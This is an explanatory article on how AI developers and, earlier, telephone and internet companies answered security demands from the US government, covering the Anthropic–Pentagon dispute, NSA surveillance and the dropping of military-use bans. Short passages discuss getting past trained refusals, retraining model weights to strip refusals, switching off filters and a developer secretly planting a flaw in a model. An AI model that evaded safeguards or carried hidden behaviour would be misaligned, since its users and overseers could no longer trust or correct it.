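# How Frontier AI Developers Answer Security and Political Demands from Their Own Governments

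## What home-government pressure on an AI company consists of

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what any existing model can do. The few such companies are mostly American or Chinese: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, among others, in China. Their main products are large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and, when connected to tools, carry out tasks with little supervision. Armies and intelligence services want these models, much as businesses do. Governments also care what the models write for the public, because so many people now read it. The developers publish rules about what customers may use the models for, and some of those rules conflict with what a government wants.

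An AI company's home government is the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. That government has power over the company's staff, its property and usually its largest market. If a foreign government makes an unwelcome demand, the company can leave that country, lose the revenue and continue operating. It can't leave its home country in the same way, because its engineers live there and most of its contracts and bank accounts fall under that country's law.

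The home government can also be a company's customer, regulator, investigator, and the authority that grants its security clearances, all at the same time. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, has dealt with the US government in several of these roles. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic spent 18 months in vetting before it received a Top Secret facility clearance from an agency of the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025). In June 2025 the government cleared Claude for sensitive unclassified work on federal cloud systems. A month later the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. When the two sides fell out in February 2026, President Trump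 threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences", a threat that an ordinary customer could not make. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic to ask what the dispute meant for them.

An American company does have constitutional rights against its own government that it may lack against a foreign one. The same court ruled for Anthropic on free speech and due process grounds. A foreign supplier in the same position often could not have made either argument.

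### Demands on use, on content and on cooperation

Demands on use concern what a government may do with a model it has obtained. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all the usage restrictions in its terms with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two restrictions, those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected that no supplier should hold a veto over the military. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed in public that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and not to private companies, but he said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. An "any lawful use" clause matters because it replaces the company's written usage restrictions with the limits of the law, and in day-to-day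 operations the government's own lawyers decide what the law allows.

Demands on content concern what a model writes. Chinese rules in force since August 2023, for example, require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Such a demand can affect many more users than a demand on use, because a rule for public chatbots changes the answers every user gets, while a military customer's terms normally affect only the military's copy.

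Demands for cooperation are the loosest group, covering user data, access to systems, help from the company's staff, and sometimes loyalty. On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in the same post told the company to be helpful during a six-month phase-out. Hegseth also announced that Anthropic would keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out in court that the Pentagon wanted continued service from a company it was forbidding its other contractors to use.

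One kind of demand can easily turn into another. The quarrel with Anthropic began over the use of its models, but by the time it reached judgment in California, the government's lawyers rested their case largely on "trust", which they said the government had lost partly because of the company's hostile statements to the press. That is close to an unwritten demand for loyalty.

### The levers, from mildest to strongest

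The mildest pressure a government can apply is to buy from someone else. Lin (2026), the federal judge who heard Anthropic's suit in California, wrote in her injunction of 26 March that the Pentagon did not have to use Anthropic's products and was free to move to other AI providers. Anthropic did not contest this. Its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued on appeal that a government that finds a model unsuitable can choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon to another vendor. How much pressure this puts on a company depends on its competition. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns, which, if true, made the threat to leave credible.

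Governments also apply pressure through contract terms. A company can negotiate a clause in a single contract or turn down that deal. But on 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring the "any lawful use" provision in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so a company that refused the clause risked losing the whole department as a customer.

Public threats add pressure before the government has used any legal power. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses" or face sanctions, and Amodei refused in a public statement on the 26th. A threat that works takes little effort from the government, and other companies hear it too. The US District Court for the Northern District of California reasoned that making a public example of a company works by deterring third parties, here presumably other AI companies and defence contractors.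 Public threats also leave evidence. The court relied heavily on Trump's and Hegseth's posts in finding that they had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

Exclusion from procurement goes further, because it takes away the company's right to compete for government work. Two American statutes allow it for "supply chain risk", roughly the danger that somebody will sabotage or subvert technology the government relies on. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, lets the secretaries of Defense, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems that an "adversary" might sabotage. The secretary must first determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must explain this to committees of Congress. Section 4713 of Title 41 is broader, because it gives a similar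 power to the head of any executive agency until the end of 2033, covers nearly every sort of information technology, and applies to risks from "any person". The supplier normally gets 30 days to answer before a decision under Section 4713, although an agency can postpone that step in urgent cases.

Section 3252 refers to an "adversary," while Section 4713 refers to "any person." The difference matters for a domestic company in a contract dispute, which is hard to describe as an adversary but is legally a person. The Pentagon used both statutes against Anthropic, and the government has insisted that the two findings are distinct agency actions, as MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported. By November 2026 Anthropic had won in California against the Section 3252 designation. It had lost over Section 4713 in the federal appeals court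 in Washington and had asked for a rehearing there.

Hegseth's post of 27 February also barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. Neither finding could justify this order, and the government later conceded in the California case that it had no statutory basis. Until the injunction a month after the post, contractors had to decide whether to risk ignoring the order.

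The strongest pressure a government can apply is a legal order to supply what the company has refused to supply. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private production for national defence. At the February meeting, Hegseth said that instead of excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon might declare it essential to national security and use the Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He chose exclusion, so the dispute did not test whether the government can use the Act to remove conditions of use from software.

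The US District Court for the Northern District of California took the pairing of these two threats as a sign of bad faith, since a company can hardly be both essential to national security and a danger to it. This inference is perhaps a little hasty, because a buyer can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and the dependence makes the distrust serious. The court had stronger evidence in the Pentagon's conduct after the designation, when Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

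### Where a company's limit can sit

Where a company places a limit determines who would notice a breach and who could remove the limit.

Government pressure is most visible in the company's usage policy, its written rules on what customers may do. The company can rewrite these rules at any time, so they are the easiest limit to undo. Anthropic had already loosened some of its rules for the Pentagon. By January 2026, its policy for military users permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. A company needs to see a customer's activity to detect a breach, and Anthropic had no direct view of how the Pentagon used its model.

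When a contract includes a limit on a model's use, neither party can remove it alone during the contract's term, and a court can in principle award damages for a breach. But the customer may be the only one who knows that a breach has occurred, especially on a classified network. A middleman can complicate things further. Anthropic's military models reached the Pentagon through partner platforms, and it was the partners who agreed to the usage policy. The government can undo a contractual limit by waiting for the next contract and demanding different terms, which is more or less what the Pentagon did.

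Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests whoever makes them. Such a limit works without monitoring, but it is only as reliable as the training, and a user who gets past it is unlikely to report it. Removing it takes technical work because a deployed Claude model is static, and Anthropic has to train a replacement to change its behaviour. The company can do that for one customer, and it made separate models, called Claude Gov, for national security users. In January 2026, Anthropic published a long "constitution" describing the values it wants Claude to have. In it, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) points out that Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models, and had said that models for the military would not necessarily get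 the same training. Abiri concludes that the limits in the Pentagon dispute were contractual and that the constitution played no part.

Training is also where a government has most reason to fear a hidden limit. The Pentagon's lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model to reflect the company's moral views. Anthropic gave evidence that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test every new Claude model before it goes into use, with prompts that imitate the intended tasks. These tests look adequate for catching an unannounced refusal. Whether they would catch something subtler is a harder technical question, but the government had the burden of proof and offered no evidence that they would miss a planted flaw.

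Real-time filters are separate programs that check requests or answers and can flag or block them. On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic runs safeguards that detect activity it considers harmful and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a much weaker filter, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Only people on the customer's side could therefore learn of a breach from the filter, and whoever operates the servers can generally switch a filter off.

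That leaves control of hosting, meaning who runs the computers on which the model sits. A developer that serves its model from its own machines can look at usage and cut off a customer who breaks the rules. Once the model runs on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government that holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, no longer depends on the vendor's policies. The paper is a single author's preprint and makes sweeping claims about the whole industry, but this one is hard to dispute, since outsiders who hold a model's weights can often retrain it to stop refusing. Most of the other limits therefore depend on who hosts the model. After the handover, the developer's remaining technical leverage is that it can decline to deliver the next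 model.

### Four questions to ask of each case

Companies have answered their governments in very different ways, and have often described the result generously. Four questions make the cases comparable.

1. Was the limit written down before the demand arrived? A rule that a company announces in the middle of a dispute may be sincere, but it could also be a bargaining chip. Anthropic's two restrictions had been in its terms for military users from the start, and the Pentagon had worked under them without treating them as a security risk.

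2. Did it survive, and in what wording? Companies rarely delete a commitment outright. They may narrow a definition, or keep the rule for the public while writing a looser one for the government.

3. Could anyone enforce it? Abiri argues that even the most principled corporate document cannot constrain state power. As a statement about the state this seems right, since a refused government can take its business to a competitor. A document can still constrain the company that wrote it, for instance by making a retreat visible to staff and customers, and a limit that nobody can police may be worth something on that account.

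4. What did it cost to keep the limit, or to drop it? The cost of keeping one sometimes appears in court papers. Anthropic estimated that the full measures against it, if they stood, would take away 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. That is a litigant's own figure. The government answered with reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, to which the court gave little weight because the injunction was by then in force. The cost of dropping a limit is harder to find, because it falls on reputation and on the willingness of staff to stay, and a company that has just given way has little reason to publish an estimate.

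## 1945 to 2015: telephone companies and the NSA's warrantless surveillance

American telecommunications companies answered secret requests from their government for more than half a century before the Pentagon made any request of an AI company. In August 1945, Army officers asked RCA, ITT and Western Union, which carried most international telegrams, to keep giving them copies, as they had during the war. The companies' lawyers doubted that this was legal, and the executives wanted protection from prosecution. Defense Secretary James Forrestal promised it in 1947, though he could speak only for the Truman administration. The arrangement, Project SHAMROCK, later passed to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications, and ran until May 1975. Towards the end, NSA analysts were selecting about 150,000 telegrams a month to read.

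A Senate committee led by Frank Church of Idaho exposed the project in 1975, and three years later Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). FISA generally requires officials to show a secret court probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Under a provision of the criminal code, a carrier could lawfully help with a wiretap if it had a court order or, in place of an informal promise like Forrestal's, the Attorney General's written certification that the law required no order.

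### After 2001: the requests and the legal assurances

On 4 October 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect the content and metadata of phone calls and internet messages inside the United States without going to the FISA court. Metadata are records about a communication, such as who called whom and when. The fullest account comes from the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009), the agency's internal watchdog, in a classified working draft that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. The draft is the agency's account of its own conduct, but the office did not expect the public to read it and included some facts that are awkward for the agency.

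The government had practical reasons for avoiding the FISA court. An ordinary FISA application took four to six weeks to give the NSA its first data, and even an emergency application took a day or more. The agency also needed an order to read a foreigner's email stored on an American server. Soon after the attacks, the House intelligence committee asked the NSA to help draft an amendment to FISA. No such amendment followed, apparently because officials feared that a public debate would reveal intelligence methods.

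The legal assurance came from inside the executive branch. The vice-president's lawyer, David Addington, drafted the authorisation. The NSA's director, Michael Hayden, said no Justice Department lawyers took part in the discussions he attended. The NSA's general counsel told Hayden the next day that he believed the order was legal, but the agency's lawyers did not formally document their reasoning.

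Two companies, which the inspector general's staff called Company A and Company B, contacted the NSA before Bush signed the order and asked how they could help. Company B offered call records, but the NSA had no authority to accept them and suggested offering them to the FBI instead. After Bush signed, NSA staff visited A, B and a third carrier, Company C, and told them that participation was voluntary. All three agreed within days. On 16 October, Hayden wrote to them that the president had authorised their assistance under Article II of the Constitution, which sets out presidential powers, with the Attorney General's legal concurrence. The agency sent 147 such letters to five companies by the end of 2006.

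Company A is probably AT&T. The New York Times and ProPublica reported in 2015, from other Snowden documents, that AT&T began handing over emails and calls within days of the order. The inspector general's staff recorded these answers from the seven companies:

| Company | First approach | Answer | What it supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | October 2001 | Agreed | Calls, emails, call records, internet metadata |
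| B | October 2001 | Agreed | The same four kinds |
| C | October 2001 | Agreed; asked in 2003 for a written legal opinion | Calls from 2001, some call records, emails and internet metadata from 2005 |
| D, an internet provider | September 2002 | Agreed | A limited amount of email, April to November 2003 |
| E | Early 2002 | Chief executive agreed; general counsel later declined | None listed |
| F, an internet provider | October 2002 | Chief executive reportedly agreed; the company stayed out | Nothing |
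| G | April 2003 | General counsel wanted outside legal advice | Nothing; the NSA withdrew |

The call records from A and B covered every call on their long-distance and international networks. Cleared employees sent them to the NSA hourly or daily. Analysts used them for "chaining", which means finding the numbers a suspect's number had contacted and working outwards from those.

Lawyers were the obstacle at Companies E, F and G. The NSA's general counsel attributed F's refusal to concerns about corporate liability. Company C also cited liability in June 2003, when it asked for the Attorney General's written opinion after 20 months of cooperation. In August the Attorney General repeated the government's assurance that the request was lawful, this time in a more formal letter, and directed the company to comply.

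The assurance failed in March 2004, when Justice Department lawyers concluded that FISA and the criminal wiretap law prohibited the bulk collection of internet metadata. This was apparently the issue behind the confrontation in Attorney General John Ashcroft's hospital room, according to the Star-Advertiser's *NSA report says internet 'metadata' logs were focus of visit to Ashcroft*. The White House counsel signed the next authorisation in place of the Attorney General, and the NSA's letters to the companies reflected the change. Eight days later, Bush withdrew the authority for bulk internet metadata collection. By July 2004 the secret court had approved an order that gave the NSA essentially the same metadata as before. All three carriers kept supplying the content of calls until January 2007.

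### Room 641A

The best public description of how a carrier copied its traffic came from Mark Klein, a technician who retired from AT&T in 2004 and took internal documents to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. AT&T's building on Folsom Street in San Francisco housed the fibre-optic links that connected its internet network to those of other companies. In 2003 AT&T had technicians insert splitters into these links. The splitters divided the light in each fibre, so that part of it continued to its destination while the rest, carrying the same data, went one floor down to Room 641A, which only NSA-cleared staff could enter. The equipment list for the room included a traffic analyser made by the company Narus, which could scan data as fast as the link carried it and pick out whatever matched a set of rules.

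The splitter copied everything on the link, including Americans' domestic traffic. Klein's documents do not show what the analyser selected or what left the building, and the government never confirmed the arrangement. The legal dispute was partly about when the NSA "acquired" a communication. In defending bulk metadata collection, NSA lawyers held that this happened only when the agency selected particular communications. Under that definition, copying a whole city's traffic would not in itself count as surveillance.

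### Qwest and Yahoo

Qwest, a Denver company that ran the telephone network in much of the western United States, became the best-known company to refuse the NSA. USA Today reported in May 2006 that the NSA had asked Qwest for its customers' call records and that Qwest had wanted the agency to go to the FISA court first. The lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's former chief executive, then said that Nacchio had asked whether the government had a warrant, learned that it had none and did not want one, and refused the request until he left in June 2002.

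Prosecutors charged Nacchio with insider trading for selling shares in 2001 while knowing that Qwest would miss its targets. He also claimed in court that he had expected large secret contracts, and that the NSA had withheld them after he turned down a request at a meeting in February 2001, before the September 11 attacks. The trial judge kept most of the classified evidence out, and a jury convicted him in 2007 on 19 counts. No court decided whether the NSA had retaliated. His claim could help his defence, which is a reason for caution but does not make it false.

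Company E in the inspector general's draft closely resembles Qwest. The NSA wanted the company's call records for security at the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, which lay in Qwest's territory, and the company's general counsel eventually refused. But according to the draft, E's chief executive agreed to cooperate on 11 February 2002, and eight days later the company submitted a written proposal for copying its records. If E was Qwest, this is hard to reconcile with the account Nacchio's lawyer gave. The NSA may have mistaken politeness for consent, as it perhaps did with Company F.

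Yahoo's refusal is far better documented, because the government released the court papers in 2014. Congress had passed the Protect America Act in August 2007, a temporary law that let the government order internet companies to help monitor people believed to be abroad without an individual court order for each. Yahoo received its orders, called directives, on 8 November and refused the same day. Its lawyer's letter, attached to the *Declaration of Matthew G. Olsen* (2014), a statement that a Justice Department official had signed in May 2008, gave four reasons:

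- The surveillance could sweep in American citizens, either because they were abroad or because they wrote to someone who was, and the Fourth Amendment protects them against unreasonable searches.
- The court could review only part of the government's paperwork, and only for "clear error", up to 180 days after the law took effect.
- Foreign intelligence had to be only "a significant purpose" of the surveillance, when Yahoo thought it should be the primary one.
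- The Act's immunity for companies expired in February 2008, while a directive could last a year.

The lawyer wrote that complying without a court order carried an "unacceptable level of liability risk" and cited the lawsuits against telephone carriers. No plaintiff in those lawsuits won a judgment against a carrier, but the suits led another company to insist on a court order.

The secret court ruled against Yahoo on 25 April 2008, in a 98-page opinion. The government let Yahoo's lawyer read a redacted copy but forbade him to take notes on one page, which described the help that Yahoo would have to give. On 6 May Yahoo announced that it would not start until the court had decided whether to suspend the order during an appeal. Government lawyers then asked for a fine. In the Department of Justice's *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt* (2014), they proposed at least $250,000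 for each day of refusal, doubling every week. At the minimum rate the sums come to this:

| Week of refusal | Fine per day | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $250,000 | $1.75 million |
| 2 | $500,000 | $5.25 million |
| 3 | $1 million | $12.25 million |
| 4 | $2 million | $26.25 million |
| 8 | $32 million | $446 million |
| 12 | $512 million | $7.17 billion |

By the end of the twelfth week, the total fines would have roughly equaled Yahoo's 2008 revenue. The NZ Herald calculated that they would have reached $117 trillion after six months. Securities law required Yahoo to report large fines, but the court had classified the order, so the company could hardly have explained them to its shareholders.

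The court never had to impose the fine. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's record of *In re Directives to Yahoo! Inc* (2008) shows that it denied Yahoo's request for a delay on 9 May. *U.S. threatened massive fine to force Yahoo to release data* (Timberg, 2014) reports that Yahoo began complying while it appealed, and that it lost the appeal on 22 August. With the court's permission, the government then showed papers from the case to other technology companies to persuade them to comply, according to the ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. Yahoo's defeat thus made it harder for other companies to refuse. Yahoo's customers knew nothing about the case. Its lawyers had at first expected to wait 25 years before they could discuss it, as they recalled in a post quoted in Techdirt's *More Yahoo vs. The NSA*.

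### The lawsuits and the immunity of 2008

The New York Times revealed the warrantless programme in December 2005. On 24 January 2006 the Attorney General sent letters to Companies A, B and C, which had been helping for more than four years. The letters used the wording of the criminal code to certify that the law had required no warrant for the companies' help. A week later EFF sued AT&T on behalf of its customers in *Hepting v. AT&T*, using Klein's documents as its main evidence.

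The government asked the federal court in San Francisco to dismiss the case, arguing that a trial would expose state secrets. In July 2006 Judge Vaughn Walker refused. He held that no reasonable company in AT&T's position could have believed that the alleged domestic dragnet was legal. Dozens of similar suits followed, and the potential damages were very large.

Congress ended the lawsuits against the telephone companies with the FISA Amendments Act of July 2008. Under Title II, a court had to dismiss a suit if the Attorney General certified that the company had acted on a written request stating that the president had authorised the activity and that it had been determined to be lawful. The NSA's letters to the companies had already met that condition. The Act did not require the determination to be correct or to have come from the Attorney General, so it also covered the weeks in March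 2004 when it had not come from him.

The Senate intelligence committee made a serious case for the immunity in 2007. It reasoned that the carriers had acted in good faith on official assurances in an emergency, and that companies that faced ruin for helping would not help next time. A phone company can't easily second-guess the president on classified facts. But Company F and Company G hesitated on the same information, and the immunity gave companies in their position less reason to do so in future.

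Walker dismissed the suits in 2009, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the immunity in December 2011. The judges reasoned that citizens still had a remedy because they could sue the government. On the same day they revived such a suit, *Jewel v. NSA*. Lower courts later dismissed it, partly because of state secrets, and it ended in 2022 when the Supreme Court declined to hear it. No court in either case ruled on whether the programme as a whole had been legal.

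### From the Snowden disclosures to Section 702 in late 2026

The 2008 Act also gave the surveillance a statutory basis. Section 702 let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American providers without an order for each target, under procedures that the FISA court approved once a year. In June 2013 the press used Snowden's documents to reveal PRISM, the programme that obtained data from internet companies under this power. EPIC's *FOIA Cases* lists Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Apple and Yahoo among the nine providers. The companies denied giving the NSA direct access to their servers.

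The same documents showed that the FISA court had been ordering a Verizon subsidiary to hand over the records of all its customers' calls. An appeals court in New York ruled in May 2015 that the statute did not authorise this. In June, fourteen years after the first secret letters, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection. Under the Act, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order to obtain those connected to a specific number or other identifier.

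Section 702 has since expired, but collection under it continues. The House voted 235 to 191 in April 2026 to extend the law until 2029, but the Senate declined to take up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. On 11 June the House also failed to pass a short extension, as Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported, and the law expired the next day. The FISA court had approved another year of surveillance in March, and under the transition rules existing directives stay in force until they expire. Providers must still obey them and still have immunity when they do, according to the Congressional Research Service. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the end date as 17 March 2027.

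Intelligence director Jay Clayton testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, but that Congress should renew the law soon so that companies would not refuse to comply. The main obstacle is a dispute over whether agencies need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' messages. The FBI reports that it made 7,413 such searches in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a community-written summary. These figures may be too low. Homeland Security Newswire's opinion article *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* describes press reports that an unpublished ruling criticised agencies for using filter tools to find Americans' messages without logging the searches. Supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. In December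 key lawmakers feared that this bill might fail, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026).

### What carries over to AI companies

A developer that accepts an "any lawful use" clause is in much the same position as the carriers in October 2001, because the customer decides whether its own conduct is lawful. The carriers' experience suggests that a customer's assurance can be unreliable. For two and a half years the NSA told them by letter that the Attorney General had approved the collection, and then the Justice Department's lawyers decided that one of the four kinds was illegal. The companies could never check the legal reasoning.

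AT&T knew what it was giving the NSA, though its customers did not, because the traffic ran through its own building. An AI developer whose model runs on a classified network does not know how the government is using it. Klein could expose Room 641A because he had worked on the cables, but an engineer at an AI company may never see anything comparable.

The law also puts less pressure on an AI company to refuse. Statutes gave telephone and email customers a right to sue a company that unlawfully disclosed their communications, and fear of such suits influenced Company C, Company F and Yahoo. A person whom the government investigates by running a purchased model over data it already holds has no obvious claim against the model's developer. The developer therefore needs immunity less and has to base any refusal on its own policy. The older pattern may still apply to users' conversations with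 a chatbot, since the company stores them much as Yahoo stored email, and the government could plausibly serve it with the same kind of directive.

The largest difference is what the government receives. Call records describe particular people, and a company that regrets handing them over can't get them back. A model contains no such records, but it can do the analysis that used to limit how much the NSA could learn from the records it held. In October 2001 the agency's new centre for analysing metadata opened with 20 analysts, reporters and programmers working in three shifts, and many of them had learned to chain calls by hand while studying Russian traffic. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* quotes a November 2026 letter in which more than two dozen advocacy groups argued that AI makes it cheaper and easier than ever to compile and analyse Americans' data at scale.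 Anthropic objects to domestic surveillance for much the same reason, which also explains why people read the surveillance wording in OpenAI's Pentagon contract so closely. FISA mainly governs how the government obtains communications, and it applies much less to records that agencies buy from data brokers. A warrant rule for Section 702 searches would also restrict analysis, but only of data collected under that law.

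## 2018 to early 2025: AI companies adopt bans on military work and drop them

The carriers that helped the NSA had published no rule against intelligence work, but AI companies published rules on military work, starting with Google in 2018. By February 2025 Google and OpenAI had deleted their bans, and Meta and Anthropic had made exceptions to their rules for American agencies. The wording matters in each case, because a company can follow a narrow rule while doing much of what readers thought the rule prohibited.

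### Google: Project Maven and the pledge of 2018

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up Project Maven in April 2017, partly because China's progress in military AI worried him. American drones were recording more video than analysts could watch, and Maven's task was to train software to pick out objects in the footage. By December, people had labelled 150,000 images as training examples. Google supplied machine-vision technology under a contract worth about $9 million. The company said the software flagged images for people to review and had no offensive use. But Maven's chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, spoke of people and computers working together "to increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects".

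In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees, some of them senior, signed a letter against the contract. They warned that it would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent" (AI Business, 2018) and asked for a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that dozens of workers resigned in May, although other reports put the number at about a dozen. At the start of June Google confirmed that it would not renew the contract. It published its AI Principles on 7 June, as CBS News reported in *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

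Google's published principles listed seven aims, such as being "socially beneficial", and four kinds of application that the company would not pursue. It would not design or deploy weapons, or other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help injure them. It would not build technology for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", or technology whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. It also ruled out technology likely to cause overall harm, unless it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

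The staff had asked Google to promise never to build warfare technology, which would have covered anything made for fighting. Google's narrower pledge depended on a product's principal purpose. Software that finds vehicles in drone footage could arguably be allowed under it, since the software's immediate purpose is to save analysts time, even if an air force then bombs the vehicles. Google also wrote that it would continue working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

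The pledge cost Google some business at first. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required certifications. By December 2022 Google was one of four companies sharing the successor contract, worth up to $9 billion, with the pledge unchanged. By May 2023 it was also selling AI services to Israel's defence ministry, as The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023) pointed out. For cloud contracts, at least, the pledge had stopped being much of an obstacle well before Google deleted it.

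Palantir, a data-analysis company with a long history of intelligence work, took over Google's part of Maven, and Congress approved the $250 million the Pentagon requested for the project in the 2021 fiscal year. The project later moved to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite and aerial images, and became a permanent programme in November 2023. In 2024 the Pentagon said it had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen. By then, the version American forces used in the Middle East combined 179 sources of data, and its operators could approve a target and send it directly to a weapon system. By the Iran war of 2026, Maven was running on Anthropic's Claude.

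### Google removes the pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its 2018 principles. James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, explained the change in a post titled *Responsible AI*, as Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) reported. The post introduced three tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It does not contain the words "weapons" or "surveillance", so readers had to compare it with the old text to notice what Google had removed.

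Manyika and Hassabis gave several reasons. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people used. Governments and international bodies had published frameworks. They also cited a "global competition" for leadership in AI. They believed that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security".

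The point about frameworks is historically fair, since few existed in 2018. But Google said it based its own reporting on a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is a voluntary guide to managing risk. It forbids no particular use, so it can't replace a pledge on weapons.

Some of the old list survived in a softer form. Google still promised to stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", and to assess whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks. These tests depend largely on Google's own judgement. Outsiders could have checked the old commitment on weapons most easily. A year later, Google (2026) still described its work as guided by the rewritten principles.

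### OpenAI: from "military and warfare" to "weapons"

OpenAI's original rule was broader than Google's. By May 2023 its usage policy banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as separate examples. Applied literally, the rule would also have covered harmless work, such as an army clerk's paperwork.

Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI would enforce its ban on military use. In March 2023 Phillip Chudoba, an associate director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told an industry conference that his agency was looking at ChatGPT and expected such technology to help predict things that a human analyst might miss. When The Intercept asked OpenAI whether its policy allowed this, a spokesperson sent a link to the policy and declined to comment further. OpenAI said only that it "may" ask violators to make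 changes, and that repeated or serious breaches could lead to suspension.

Customers could also get around OpenAI's ban through Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which resold the models through its own cloud service under its own terms. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* summarises a WIRED report in which unnamed sources said the Pentagon experimented with that service in 2023, while the ban still stood. Microsoft confirmed that the service became available to the US government that year but did not say when the Pentagon got access. If the account is right, the industry's strictest written rule against military use did not keep the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models.

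On 10 January 2024 OpenAI rewrote its usage policy without an announcement and removed the words "military and warfare". The new version still barred people from using the service to "harm yourself or others", and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported the deletion two days later. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) describes that day's revision only as making the policies clearer and more specific to each service.

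Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company aimed to create universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. He would not say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. OpenAI then gave Engadget a fuller explanation, reported in *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*. The company said it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that it "was not clear" whether the old policy allowed this. It said the new policy still banned harming people, developing weapons, communications surveillance and destroying property.

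This explanation is partly convincing. DARPA had announced the project in August 2023, so OpenAI had spent about five months helping a Pentagon agency while its policy banned "military and warfare". But an exception for defensive cybersecurity would have solved that problem, and OpenAI instead deleted the whole category. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems who had written with OpenAI researchers about military risks, told The Intercept that the new policy emphasised compliance with the law over safety. A requirement to comply with the law still allows much of what armies do.

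Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, objected that the narrower word "weapons" would let OpenAI support the systems around a weapon, such as command and control, while claiming to have no part in the weapon itself.

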